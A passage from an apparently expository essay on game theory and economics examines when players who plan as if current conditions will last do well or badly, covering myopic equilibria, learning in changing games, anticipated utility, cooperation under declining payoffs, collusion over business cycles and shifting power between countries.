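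One of the lecture's examples is a simulated economy in which traders can accept a good that is costly to store because it is easier to trade away. If the traders are patient, they do so in the economy's only stationary equilibrium. The artificial traders settled on a different pattern of trade because their learning algorithm in effect made them impatient. Artificial traders with another kind of algorithm reached the equilibrium in 25 of 30 runs. Very patient agents also behave like impatient ones in the basic model of Yu and colleagues.

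The fixed-parameter assumption does have an advantage here over more elaborate theories of learning, because it needs fewer free parameters. Robert Lucas warned economists to "beware of theorists bearing free parameters", a phrase that Sargent's book made popular. A theory in which sellers learn from past prices needs at least a starting belief and a speed of learning. In the lecture's simulations, an economist with 50,000 observations could learn little more about the starting belief than one with 5,000, since its influence fades as the sellers learn. Sellers who always expect the last price to recur have neither of these parameters. If the price equals a + b times the expected price, plus a random shock, then with these sellers it equals a + b times the last price, plus the shock, which anyone with enough data can check.

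But the modeller still has to decide which quantities the players hold fixed, and the flu and COVID-19 forecasts show that this choice can matter as much as any parameter.

Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, answers the charge of arbitrariness by pointing out that every model rests on very special assumptions, including the assumption of full rationality. The modeller still has to defend the fixed-parameter assumption in particular. Rubinstein's standard is that a model of bounded rationality should specify a procedure of reasoning that makes sense and bears some relation to what people do. The fixed-parameter assumption clearly specifies a procedure, but experiments are needed to show whether people follow it.

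### What everyone is supposed to know

Common knowledge of the assumption is the hardest premise to make sense of. Suppose again that the benefit of sharing falls from 5 to 4, 3, 2 and 1. Players can't know at the start that it will stay at 5, because it won't. The premise must therefore mean that everyone knows the rule that everyone follows, which is to plan as if the current value will last and to start again when it changes. But anyone who knows that players will have to start again also knows that the value may change, and so has reason to doubt the forecasts the rule produces.

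Players also see the forecasts fail. In this example, each forecast is too high by exactly 1, so a player could correct the next one by subtracting 1. Eusepi and Preston (2023), in *A Short History in Defence of Adaptive Learning*, explain that economists gave up on similar forecasting rules in the 1960s and 1970s largely because they led to predictable errors. They defend modern learning models partly because these set a minimum standard of rationality. If the gap between what people expect and what happens becomes too large, people should notice and change their forecasting method. Players who have common knowledge that they all use the no-change rule, and who keep using it after four identical errors, do not meet any such standard.

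One way to justify the assumption is to suppose that players have no memory. In the basic model of Yu and colleagues, agents keep no records, so they can't notice that their forecasts fail. But once the model adds reputation scores, agents would have to remember how their neighbours have behaved while overlooking the improvement in their own estimates.

For some results the modeller can drop the premise. Refusing is dominant in the sharing game, so an agent will refuse if it believes that its partner's future actions don't depend on its own, even without knowing how the partner reasons. The premise matters more when the best action depends on what the other player will do. If two firms hold demand fixed but still think strategically about each other's prices, each needs to know what level of demand the other is assuming.

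Other models of bounded rationality don't require such knowledge even then. In one of Rubinstein's examples, voters choose between Left, Centre and Right. Left and Right are each the first choice of 40 per cent of voters, who rank Centre second, and Centre is the first choice of the other 20 per cent. Each voter asks two people how they intend to vote. If both name the same candidate, the voter assumes that the election is already decided and votes for their own favourite. If the two people name different candidates, the voter chooses the one they prefer. Voting intentions settle with about 24 per cent of Left and Right supporters switching to Centre, who wins with 39 per cent of the vote. The model gives a definite prediction even though voters never need to know how anyone else decides.

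### Treating the assumption as a description of behaviour

The best reply to these objections is that the assumption describes what players do, not what they believe. Keynes's investors know that the present state of affairs won't last, but they act on it because they have nothing better to go on. Players could all know, without contradiction, that the benefit will change, that nobody knows in which direction, and that everyone will therefore plan on the current value. They will make errors in every period, but the errors will have no pattern, so experience gives nobody a reason to change methods.

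This reply works only if the direction of change is unpredictable. In Yu and colleagues' network, it is predictable at the start, because the agents are learning and their errors shrink. An agent that knows it is learning has reason to expect a partner's help to be worth less next month than today. The reply becomes more plausible later, when the errors have levelled off and the benefit moves up and down around a steady average. A different defence, which appeals to anticipated utility, is that agents often lose little by planning on estimates they will later revise.

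A modeller could go further and claim only that players act as though they forecast and optimise, perhaps out of habit, without saying how they reason. This avoids the objections to perfect planning and common knowledge, but it also gives up the argument from bounded rationality. Limits on computation can explain why players don't behave like the perfect planners of game theory, but not why they should behave like optimisers who forecast no change. Satisficers, trend followers and Simon's house seller have the same limits and behave differently. Rubinstein would also object, since he calls a model in which people violate some requirement of rationality, with no reasoning procedure to account for it, "a bad model".

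A description of behaviour alone is also hard to apply to new circumstances. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, another lecture in the same series, separates a decision rule into a forecasting part, which should change when the environment does, and an optimising part, which depends only on preferences and technology. Someone who has observed only the combined behaviour in one environment can't tell how it will change in another.

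Suppose a fish stock has always risen and fallen unpredictably, so that the current stock was the best forecast of next year's. The government then introduces quotas that make up half of any shortfall each year. If the stock is now 20 tonnes below normal, the best forecast for next year is 10 tonnes below. Boat owners who used the no-change forecast because it worked should now drop it, while those who used it out of habit, or because it was all they could manage, may keep using it and expect a shortfall of 20 tonnes. Both groups behaved identically before the quotas, so the government can't tell from the earlier data which kind of owner it is dealing with.

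## When the assumption gives the right answer or nearly so

Players sometimes lose nothing by assuming that current conditions will last. The simplest case is a game in which players' choices in one period have no effect on later periods. For example, two ice-cream sellers on a beach have more customers on hot days, but if today's prices don't affect tomorrow's weather, customers or rival, each seller only has to choose the best price for today. A seller who believes the heat will last forever then sets the same price as one with a perfect weather forecast.

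Most games are harder because today's choice affects tomorrow. Some of them can still be solved as a static game, which has only one period.

### Games that a static game can solve

The operations researcher Matthew Sobel described one such class. Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, calls an equilibrium of a stochastic game "myopic" if players can find it by solving a static game. He gave three main conditions:

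1. Each player's payoff in a period is a term for the current state plus a term for the current actions.
2. The chances of each possible next state depend on the actions and not on the current state.
3. Players can go on repeating the static solution forever.

Amir (2001), in *Stochastic Games in Economics and Related Fields*, puts the conditions in symbols. If a player's payoff is K(a) + L(z), where a is everyone's actions and z is the state, the static game to solve has the payoff

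K(a) + δ · E[ L(next state), given a ].

Tomorrow's state term depends only on what players do today, so each player can discount it and add it to today's payoff. Moving every state term back one period in this way makes the periods independent of one another.

Take the sharing game with b = 2 and c = 1, and add a bonus of 3 for each player in a rich period, whatever the players do in it. The next period is rich if both share and poor otherwise. With δ = 0.5, a rich period tomorrow is worth 1.5 today, and the static game is:

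| | Other shares | Other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | −1 |
| **Refuse** | 2 | 0 |

Sharing is now the best response to sharing, so sharing in every period is an equilibrium of the full game.

Amir points out that the static game is usually not the one-period game. A player who holds the state fixed leaves out the 1.5, faces the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and refuses. Sobel's result therefore supports only the part of the assumption that concerns opponents. The player is right to expect the other to repeat its action, because in this equilibrium the other does the same thing in every state, but would be wrong to expect the state to stay the same regardless of the player's own action.

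The first condition fails in the two-state game of Geng and colleagues, where the rich state raises the benefit of sharing from 2 to 5. A rich period is worth 3 more to a player only if the partner shares during it, so players cannot value it today without forecasting whether their partner will share tomorrow. To see why the second condition is needed, suppose that a poor period always leads to another poor one. Players in the poor state gain nothing by sharing, while players in the rich state can still sustain sharing, so no single static game gives both answers.

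A shop that stocks lamps illustrates the third. It buys them for 2 and sells them for 3, its discount factor is 0.9, and each day's demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10. Its action is the number of lamps on the shelf after the morning delivery. If the shop considers only today's profit, it should stock 4. But an unsold lamp saves the shop 2 tomorrow, and with that saving included, it should stock 9. The shop sells at least one lamp a day, so it can always restock to 9. If it starts with 30, it can't use this solution until it has sold down its stock.

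Amir's version of the result lets a player take any feasible action when the static solution is not feasible. That can't be right if the game starts in such a state, since the shop with 30 lamps could then order a hundred more. Köchel's (1985) *A Note on "Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games"* had already corrected some oversights in Sobel's paper. It gives an example showing that Sobel's assumptions must be somewhat stronger, and offers several ways to strengthen or change them so that myopic policies are best from every initial state.

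A static game can also lack equilibria that the full game has. In the sharing game at δ = 0.3, the bonus is worth only 0.9 today, so refusing is dominant in the static version. But "share when rich, refuse when poor" is an equilibrium of the full game. Sharing in a rich state is worth 4/(1 − 0.3), or about 5.7, while refusing earns 5 once and nothing afterwards.

Later work added further classes. Sobel (1990), in *Myopic Solutions of Affine Dynamic Models*, applied new conditions to harvesting in fish farms and to advertising by competing firms. Sobel and Wei (2010), in *Myopic Solutions of Homogeneous Sequential Decision Processes*, found a class in which the reward is *homogeneous* in the state, meaning that multiplying the state by some factor multiplies the reward by a power of that factor. This can help, for example, an investor who wants the highest expected square root of her final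 wealth. Each year she can put part of her wealth into an asset that either doubles or loses 60 per cent, with equal chances. Doubling her wealth multiplies every possible result by the same number, so the best proportion to invest doesn't depend on how rich she is. It is two thirds every year, and she can work it out as though each year were the last.

Real games will rarely meet such conditions exactly. Kantawala (2025), in *Epsilon-Optimal Policies for Average-Cost Separable MDPs with Perturbations*, considers one decision-maker who cares about the long-run average reward. The rewards and transitions depart from Sobel's first two conditions by an amount proportional to a small number ε. The action that was best at ε = 0 loses at most Cε per period, where C depends on the problem. A player whose opponents all repeat their actions faces a problem of this kind, so a repeated static equilibrium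 should still be close to an equilibrium when the conditions nearly hold. But C can be large if the effects of the starting state fade slowly, and the result holds only for small enough ε.

### When the equilibrium moves slowly

In Sobel's games the equilibrium does not move. In games where it does, players who respond to last period's conditions will lag behind it, and a short calculation gives an upper bound on the distance.

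Let xₜ be the players' actions at date t and eₜ the equilibrium under the conditions at that date. Each player chooses its next action as the best response to the conditions and actions at date t. Suppose that these responses shrink distances, so that the distance from xₜ₊₁ to eₜ is at most k times the distance from xₜ to eₜ, with k less than 1. Suppose also that the equilibrium moves by at most Δ per period. Then

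lagₜ₊₁ ≤ k · lagₜ + Δ.

Applying this n times gives

lagₙ ≤ kⁿ · lag₀ + Δ(1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹).

The first term dies away and the sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − k), so the lag settles at or below Δ/(1 − k).

Two firms sell the same good in a market of size A. If one firm produces q, the other's best response is (A − q)/2, which changes by half as much as q does, so k = 0.5. In equilibrium each firm produces A/3. If A grows by 3 each period, the equilibrium rises by 1 each period and the bound on the lag is 2. In the table, both firms start in equilibrium at A = 30.

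| Period | Market size | Equilibrium output | Actual output | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 33 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 36 | 12 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 39 | 13 | 12.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 42 | 14 | 13.375 | 0.625 |

The lag settles at two thirds, a third of the bound. When both firms produce too little, each responds by producing more than the old equilibrium amount, which happens to be the direction the market is moving. The bound also has to cover games where the responses don't help in this way. If two shops each want to charge the average of a cost index and the other's last price, and the index rises by 1 a period, their prices end up exactly 2 behind it, which equals the bound.

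The firms lose little from the mistake. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is A minus total output. Once the lag has settled, each firm produces 1 less than its best response to its rival's current output, which lowers its profit by 1 per period. When A = 30, its profit is about 106, so the loss is under 1 per cent, and the percentage falls as the market grows. Each firm also earns more than the 100 it would earn in equilibrium, because the lag keeps output down and the price up.

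Everything here rests on k being less than 1, which fails in this market when there are three or more firms.

*Tracking solutions of time-varying variational inequalities* (Hadiji, Sachs and Guzmán, 2024) proves a version of the bound for squared lags. With k = 0.5, the sum of the squared lags is at most four times the sum of the squared movements of the equilibrium, plus twice the initial squared lag. Squaring gives more weight to sudden changes than to gradual ones. In the duopoly, the squared lags add up to about 5 if the equilibrium rises by 1 in each of ten periods, but about 133 if it rises by 10 all at once.

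Slow change isn't enough if the players' adjustments don't bring them closer to their best actions in every period. Hadiji and colleagues warn against ignoring small regular fluctuations for this reason. Suppose a player adjusts its action by half the slope of its payoff, and the slope equals its distance from the best action in odd periods and ten times that distance in even periods. The player halves the distance in odd periods, but in even periods it overshoots and ends up four times as far away on the other side. The distance therefore doubles every two periods, although the best action never moves. In richer examples, Hadiji and colleagues found that the same kind of rule can settle down, cycle or behave chaotically, depending on the size of the steps.

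Players may also see the conditions only through noise. Suppose the equilibrium rises by 0.1 a period and a player observes it with a random error of variance 1. If the player moves all the way to each new observation, it lags by only 0.1, but its mean squared error is 1.01, nearly all of it noise. If it moves 27 per cent of the way, it lags by 0.37, and its mean squared error is only 0.29. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, bounds the total error by a sum of three terms, for the starting error, the noise and the movement, and derives the size of step that balances the last two. In this example it is

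(2 × 0.1² / 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.27.

So a player should treat the latest value as permanent only when conditions move a lot compared with the noise. Otherwise the player should smooth the observations, much as the paint factory's planners smoothed their sales figures. Khodadadian also shows that, over a range of drift that includes this example, no other method can improve on a well-chosen step size by more than a constant factor, even with access to later observations. The guarantee is loose, since his proof allows a factor of about 8,000. To choose the step size, the player needs to know how fast conditions drift and how noisy the observations are. Khodadadian gets around this by running several step sizes side by side and favouring those that have done best, but that takes extra observations of the target.

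All these bounds measure distance to an equilibrium of the current stage game. As Hadiji and colleagues acknowledge, the bounds leave out planning for the long-term consequences of one's own actions. In the sharing game, a player who follows the stage-game equilibrium with no lag refuses in every period, even at δ = 0.99.

### Learning rules that follow a changing game

Computer scientists have studied the same problem for players who learn by trial and error. Many learning algorithms have a *no-regret* guarantee, meaning that in the long run the player's average payoff is at least as high as any single action would have earned against the same actions by opponents. When every player in an unchanging game uses such an algorithm, their play approaches the game's coarse correlated equilibria.

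In a changing game the guarantee can be worth little, as Crippa, Gur and Light (2025) show in *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems*. Their example has two sellers who can each charge 1 or 2. Customers don't mind high prices much in the first half of the season, so 2 is the better price whatever the rival does. In the second half customers are more sensitive, so 1 is always better. In their simulations, sellers who both used Exp3, a standard no-regret algorithm, learned to charge 2 in the first half but didn't settle on 1 in the second.

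A calculation with their numbers suggests why. Before the change, while both sellers charge 2, that price earns each of them about 0.96 per potential customer, against 0.66 for charging 1, so its lead in total earnings grows by about 0.30 every period. After the change, charging 1 earns about 0.20 more if the rival also charges 1, but little more than 0.01 more if the rival still charges 2. Even if the rival switched at once, the second half would need to be about one and a half times as long as the first for the low price to overtake the high one in total earnings. A seller who could see the customers' new sensitivity and assumed it would last would switch immediately.

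Crippa and colleagues look instead at algorithms that do as well as the best sequence of actions with a limited number of switches. They prove that under mild conditions such algorithms follow the moving equilibria on average, provided that this benchmark allows at least as many switches as the game has changes, and that changes become rare relative to the length of play. For example, a game that changes 100 times over 10,000 periods and 1,000 times over a million would qualify. Such an algorithm can be built by restarting an ordinary no-regret algorithm from time to time. Between restarts, the player treats conditions as constant, as in the fixed-parameter assumption. Crippa and colleagues also show that, in games where each player always has one best reply, the error can grow in proportion to the length of play if one player's benchmark allows too few switches, even if everybody else responds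 perfectly in every period.

Gradually reducing the weight on older earnings also works. If the seller in the example gave each period's earnings 0.9 times the weight of the next period's, the high price's accumulated lead could never exceed 3. The seller would switch within 30 periods of the change, however long the season had already lasted and even if the rival stayed at 2. *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds such weights into the measure of regret for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It gives conditions under which this regret falls to zero, which guarantees that play approaches the current equilibrium. Its bounds depend on how much the equilibrium and the payoffs change.

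These games change regardless of what the players do. *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) obtains a tracking guarantee even though the state depends on the players' actions as well as on outside disturbances. But its players have a common interest, so the threats and rewards that can sustain sharing hardly arise.

### Acting on an estimate that will change

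A player may also know that conditions are constant but be unsure what they are. The economist David Kreps proposed anticipated utility for this situation. The player updates its estimates by Bayes' rule but plans as though its current estimates were final. A fully Bayesian player would also take its future learning into account when planning.

Cogley and Sargent (2008), in *Anticipated Utility and Rational Expectations as Approximations of Bayesian Decision Making*, computed the exact Bayesian plan for people who must smooth their consumption without knowing the probabilities they face. They compared it with Kreps's anticipated-utility shortcut and with the usual rational-expectations approach, which assumes people know the true probabilities from the start. Kreps's shortcut came closer to the exact plan in several examples. The rational-expectations approach also misrepresented the *market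 price of risk*, the extra return investors demand for bearing risk. According to the 2005 working-paper version, both the Bayesian and the anticipated-utility models raise that price.

The error from Kreps's shortcut shrinks as evidence accumulates. Suppose each year is either good or bad for a household's income, and the household starts out thinking that every possible frequency of bad years is equally likely, so its estimate is one half. The shortcut holds this estimate fixed and puts the chance of two bad years in a row at 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. A Bayesian household knows that a bad first year would raise its estimate to 2/3, so it puts the chance at 1/2 × 2/3, or about 0.33. The shortcut therefore understates the risk of a long run of bad luck, and the household saves too little against it. After 49 good years and 49 bad ones, the two figures are 0.25 and 0.2525. If bad years really come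 40 per cent of the time, a household with rational expectations would put the chance at 0.16 from the beginning, which is initially much further from the Bayesian answer than the shortcut's 0.25.

The shortcut fails more seriously when players learn only by trying things. A boat owner earns 5 a trip on a familiar fishing ground. A new ground would earn either 8 every time or nothing, with equal chances, and one trip would settle which. Under anticipated utility, the owner estimates the new ground at 4, never goes there, and never finds out. With δ = 0.9, staying is worth 50. Trying the new ground once is worth

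4 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50) = 62.5.

If the owner could learn the answer by watching other boats, the shortcut would cost nothing.

Governments can face the boat owner's problem. In *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation* (2005), Cogley, Colacito and Sargent consider a policy maker who has two models of the economy. In one, higher inflation lowers unemployment, and in the other it doesn't. Choosing a different rate of inflation might reveal which model is right. To isolate how experimentation affects policy, they solve the problem once for a policy maker who experiments and once for one who doesn't.

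### One foresighted player in a large population

A player also has reason to look ahead because others might respond to its behaviour. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) reviews the standard argument for ignoring this. If each player meets a randomly chosen stranger in every period, a player is unlikely to meet the same person again for a long time, or even someone that person has met. If the population is large enough given the players' discount factor, it is not worth giving up payoff today to influence a stranger. The same reasoning applies to Mouzouni's crowds.

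Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal Experience*, tested the argument by adding one rational player to a large population of people who learn from their own past encounters. He found that the rational player sometimes has reason to act against its immediate interest, because behaviour spreads through such a population by contagion.

For example, suppose 1,000 players meet in random pairs and each chooses A or B. Two players who both choose A get 2 each, two who both choose B get 1 each, and two who differ get nothing. Ordinary players expect the next partner to behave like one of their last two partners, chosen at random, so they choose A if either of those two did. At first everyone chooses B. Then one player who looks ahead chooses A once, earning 0 instead of 1 that period, and goes back to B until A has become common. Its partner chooses A in the next two periods, and the people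 that partner meets then do the same. The number choosing A grows as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, approaching half the population by about the fifteenth period and nearly everyone by the twentieth. From then on the player earns 2 a period instead of 1. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the plan is worth about 10.5, compared with 10 for always choosing B.

In a population of a million, the same spread takes about 14 periods longer than in a population of a thousand. The discounted value of the later gains is then only about 0.3, less than the player loses by starting, so the player does best to ignore its own influence. Because the delay grows so slowly with population size, a patient player may need to be in a very large population before ignoring its influence is the right choice.

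In *Overcoming Inefficient Lock-in in Coordination Games with Sophisticated and Myopic Players*, Aidas Masiliūnas studies a similar mixture of players and asks when those who anticipate how the others learn can free a group stuck in an inferior outcome.

Even players who are right to ignore their own influence can be wrong to assume that others won't change their behavior. Fudenberg and Levine give an example in which two players each earn 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. Each believes that the other chooses A and B with fixed probabilities and estimates these by counting past choices, a rule known as *fictitious play*. Both start out thinking B slightly more likely, so both choose A. Now A looks more likely, so both choose B, and they keep switching together forever, earning nothing. In the long run, each player chooses A half the time and B half the time, as in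 one of the game's equilibria, where both choose at random. Fudenberg and Levine consider a constant environment a reasonable first hypothesis in many situations, but they don't expect people to keep believing in it when it fails this obviously.

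## When the game changes for outside reasons

A fish stock can fall because the sea is warming, and a market can shrink because fashions change. Players can't influence such a change, but it still affects how they treat each other, because it alters how much each has to lose if cooperation breaks down. A player who responds to threats but treats the payoffs as fixed can therefore misjudge whether cooperation will last.

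### Steady growth and steady decline

Suppose that the benefit and the cost of sharing both change by a factor g each period. Against a grim trigger player, sharing forever is worth

(b − c) · (1 + δg + (δg)² + …) = (b − c)/(1 − δg),

as long as δg is below 1. Refusing is still worth b, so sharing is a best response when

δg ≥ c/b.

Growth has the same effect as more patience, and decline has the same effect as less patience. The table gives two examples with b = 2 and c = 1, where refusing is worth 2.

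| | δ | δg | Sharing, with payoffs held fixed | Sharing, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs shrink, g = 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 2.5 | 1.92 |
| Payoffs grow, g = 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 1.82 | 2.17 |

In the shrinking game, a player who holds payoffs fixed will share and expect sharing to last. A foresighted partner refuses at once, and the player loses 1. In the growing game, the same player refuses and gives up the chance of 2.17.

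If both players make the same mistake, they go on sharing in the shrinking game because b/c never changes, and each gets 1.92, whereas foresighted players would get nothing. In the growing game both refuse to share and get nothing, although they could have sustained sharing.

In the network model of Yu and colleagues, the benefit shrinks but the cost doesn't. With a partner in good standing, an agent shares when b/c exceeds the earlier threshold, χ = (1 − δr)/[δ(1 − r)]. Sharing costs c today and earns a reward later, when b will be smaller, so an agent that foresaw the decline would replace δ with δg in this formula. With δ = 0.99, r = 0.95 and a benefit that shrinks by 10 per cent a period, the threshold rises from about 1.20 to about 3.45. (Yu and colleagues don't consider this case, so the figures are an extension of their formula.)

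That threshold applies to a single act of sharing. An agent that had to choose between always sharing and never sharing would need b/c to be about 37.6, because it would keep losing c long after b had shrunk to almost nothing. The two comparisons agree when the benefit is constant, but when it shrinks, the single act is the right test because an agent can stop sharing at any time.

The agents' mistake helps them here too. If b/c starts at 10 and the same two agents meet in every period, sharing benefits the pair for 22 periods. The agents share for 21 of those periods if they hold b fixed, but for only 11 if they allow for the decline.

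### A decline that everyone can see coming

Even the agents who share for 11 periods are leaving something out, which is that their partners will also stop. To see what happens when players take this into account, suppose that c = 1 and δ = 0.9, and that the benefit starts at 5 and falls by 0.1 every period, so that b = 5 − 0.1t. (The calculations in this example are illustrative and not from a published study.)

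Players who hold b fixed and use the grim trigger share while δ ≥ c/b. This requires b to be at least 1.11, so they share in periods 0 to 38. Each gains 4 in the first period and 0.2 in the last, for an undiscounted total of 81.9. Sharing in period 39 would have added only 0.1 to each player's total.

Foresighted players who have common knowledge of all this never share. From period 40 onwards the benefit is no greater than the cost, so nobody will share, regardless of what happened earlier. In period 39, a player who refuses has no future sharing to lose, so both refuse. The same is true of period 38, and so on back to period 0.

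This is backward induction, which Kearns and colleagues use for games with a known last period. This game doesn't have one, but the method still works because a single argument covers every period from 40 on. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) uses the same two steps for another game with changing payoffs. It first solves an entire distant stretch of play, then works back through the finitely many periods before it. The paper calls this "backward induction from infinity" and gives conditions under which its conclusion holds at every discount factor below 1.

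The assumption is false in every period, and the players could easily notice this, yet it leaves each of them 81.9 better off. If only one player foresaw the decline, little would change. That player would share until period 37, refuse in period 38, and end up with 82.9, while the other would get 80.7. Sharing collapses completely only when each player foresees the decline, knows that the other does, and knows that the other knows it.

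A small doubt about whether the other player is foresighted can therefore be enough to restore cooperation. Suppose a foresighted player thinks the other may hold b fixed, but will otherwise refuse in every period. The player loses 1 by sharing in period 0, but if the other does hold b fixed, sharing leads to later gains worth about 27 today. The player should share if it thinks the chance that the other holds b fixed is more than about 3.7 per cent. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review, describes a general result from 1982. Doubt about the other player's rationality can support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, if the game is long enough or the doubt is great enough, and if the payoffs satisfy some simple inequalities. Limited foresight can have a similar effect.

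*Refundable Deposits* (2026) proposes a remedy for players who have no such doubts. Each player hands over a deposit at the start, and anyone who breaks the agreement loses it as well as future cooperation. In the example, a deposit of 1.13 each would be enough. Sharing is a best response in every period from 0 to 39 if each player gets the deposit back in period 40, without interest, unless that player was the first to refuse.

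### When nobody knows the end date

Players in a real decline seldom know exactly when cooperation will stop being worthwhile, but they can still use backward induction if they know the latest possible date. For example, if they know only that the benefit falls by between 0.05 and 0.2 each period, they know it will reach 1 by period 80 at the latest, and they can reason backward from there.

The argument fails if there is no latest date by which sharing must end. Suppose the benefit, b, starts at 5 and in each period has a 10 per cent chance of falling by 1. The average decline is still 0.1 a period until b reaches 1, where sharing is no longer worthwhile. When b is 2, there is a 0.9 probability that sharing will still be worthwhile in the next period, so the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, well above the threshold of 0.5. When b is higher, players have even more to lose by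 refusing. Foresighted players can therefore share until b falls to 1, which takes 40 periods on average and gives each an expected total of 100.

Players who hold b fixed do exactly the same. At the start they value sharing at 40 when it is actually worth about 31.5, but both figures are far above the 5 they would get by refusing. Holding b fixed therefore doesn't lower their payoff, but it no longer gives them an advantage over foresighted players either. Many declines probably resemble this case more than the steady slide to period 40, although some, such as the run-up to a contract's expiry, have a date that everyone knows.

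### Collusion in booms and recessions

Firms that sell the same product can cooperate by all keeping their prices high. Economists call this *collusion*, and it needs no formal agreement if each firm expects any price cut to start a price war. Collusion works like sharing in the sharing game. Demand for the product often changes for reasons the firms don't control.

Suppose two firms have no costs, and each customer buys one unit at any price up to 1. If the firms charge the same price, they split the customers. A firm that charges slightly less than its rival gets them all, but a price war then cuts both firms' profits to zero forever. With constant demand, undercutting doubles a firm's profit once, so colluding at a price of 1 is a best response if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.5, regardless of the number of customers. Firms with δ = 0.54 that hold demand fixed will therefore collude at a price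 of 1 whether demand is high or low.

Now suppose each period is equally likely to be a slump with 60 customers or a boom with 140. This is a small version of the model in Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*. (The numbers are illustrative, here and in the other examples about firms.) Today's demand doesn't help predict tomorrow's, so a price war would lose each firm the same future profit in either state. If the firms always charged 1, that loss would be worth 50 × 0.54/0.46, or about 58.7. Undercutting gains a firm 30 in a slump but 70 in a boom, which is more than the loss, so the firms can't sustain a price of 1 in a boom.

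The firms do best by charging less in booms, which makes undercutting less tempting. Lower boom prices also reduce the future profits a firm would lose by undercutting. With both effects included, the highest price they can sustain in a boom is about 0.61, while in a slump they can still charge 1. These "price wars" are part of the collusion, and firms in the model never carry out the punishment.

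In a real business cycle, however, firms can predict something about future demand from high demand today. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, let demand rise and fall in a predictable cycle. They find that the gain from undercutting is greatest in booms but that collusion is hardest in recessions. Fabra (2003), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, explains why by comparing two dates with the same demand, one when demand is rising and one when it is falling. The gain from undercutting is the same at both, but a price war destroys more profit when demand is rising because the best periods are about to come. The table applies this to the two firms, again with δ = 0.54, when the number of customers repeats the cycle 60, 100, 140, 100.

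| Customers now | Customers next period | Highest price the firms can sustain | Price if firms hold demand fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 140 | 1 | 1 |
| 140 | 100 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.93 | 1 |

With 100 customers, the firms can charge the full price when demand is rising but not when it is falling. The lowest price comes at the peak, which counts as part of the recession because, as Fabra notes, a "boom" in Haltiwanger and Harrington's sense is a period that higher demand will follow. The low price at the peak therefore doesn't favour Rotemberg and Saloner, although it may appear to.

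The last column shows that the fixed-parameter assumption leaves nothing to disagree about, because firms that hold demand fixed charge 1 throughout the business cycle. They also earn more than firms that foresee the temptation. With random demand, each earns an average of 50 a period, compared with about 36 for the foresighted firms, and customers pay the difference.

The two theories differ in the forecast that firms make when demand is high. *Collusion over the Business Cycle*, by Bagwell and Staiger, treats both possibilities in one model, where demand switches at random between fast and slow growth. In this model, the highest prices that firms can sustain may rise in booms if fast growth tends to continue, and may fall if slow growth tends to follow. So it matters a good deal whether a firm holds the level of demand or its growth rate fixed, as it did for the epidemic forecasters.

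The evidence doesn't settle which theory is right. In their 1984 working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner reject the common view that price wars come in recessions. They point to price wars among railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, which broke out when demand was high. They were also surprised to find that cement prices tended to fall when the economy was growing, although cement was a standard example of an industry whose cartels broke up in recessions.

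The cement evidence may have another explanation, because Fabra lists cement among the industries where firms have little spare capacity. Fabra shows that if capacity is tight enough, the result of Haltiwanger and Harrington reverses and collusion becomes harder when demand is rising. Suppose each of the two firms can serve at most 80 customers. In a price war with 140 customers, a firm can let its rival sell out at a low price and still charge 1 to the remaining 60. It earns 60 instead of the 70 it would get by colluding, so the war costs it 10 a period. With 60 customers, the rival can serve them all, so the firm earns nothing and the war costs it 30. Cement prices could therefore be low in booms because firms expect the boom to continue and know that it will weaken any punishment.

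Khan and Strathearn (2018), in *Collusion and Antitrust Filings over the Business Cycle*, build on Haltiwanger and Harrington's work with a model in which demand changes are persistent and an antitrust authority monitors firms. Firms in the model collude more in booms than in recessions, and Khan and Strathearn test a prediction of the theory. Antitrust filings are an imperfect measure of collusion because they record only the collusion that authorities pursued.

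Interest rates can also change, and with them the weight that firms put on the future. Dal Bó (2002), in *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations*, shows that collusive prices and profits then depend on both the level of the discount factor and how much it varies. Suppose that there are always 100 customers and that the discount factor is 0.46 or 0.64 with equal chances in each period. When it is 0.46, firms that hold it fixed think that collusion can't last, because 0.46 is below 0.5. But it will average 0.55 in later periods, so a price war would cost a firm 0.46 × 50/(1 − 0.55), or about 51, slightly more than the 50 it would gain by undercutting. If the two values were 0.4 and 0.7, the average would be the same, but the loss when the discount factor is 0.4 would be only about 44, and firms could not sustain the full price.

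### Power that is about to shift

In these examples, holding the payoffs fixed often helped both sides, sometimes at the expense of their customers. In disputes between countries, it can prevent a war but leave one side much worse off than if it had fought.

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why countries fight when war is costly and both could gain by agreeing to its likely result in advance. One of his answers is that the balance of power may be about to change. Suppose that two countries are dividing something worth 1 per period, such as the revenue from a disputed territory. With δ = 0.9, the whole stream is worth 10. Either can start a war at any time, which costs each of them 1, and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining country would win with probability 0.7 today but only 0.3 from next period onwards. (The numbers are illustrative and appear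 in neither Fearon's nor Powell's work.)
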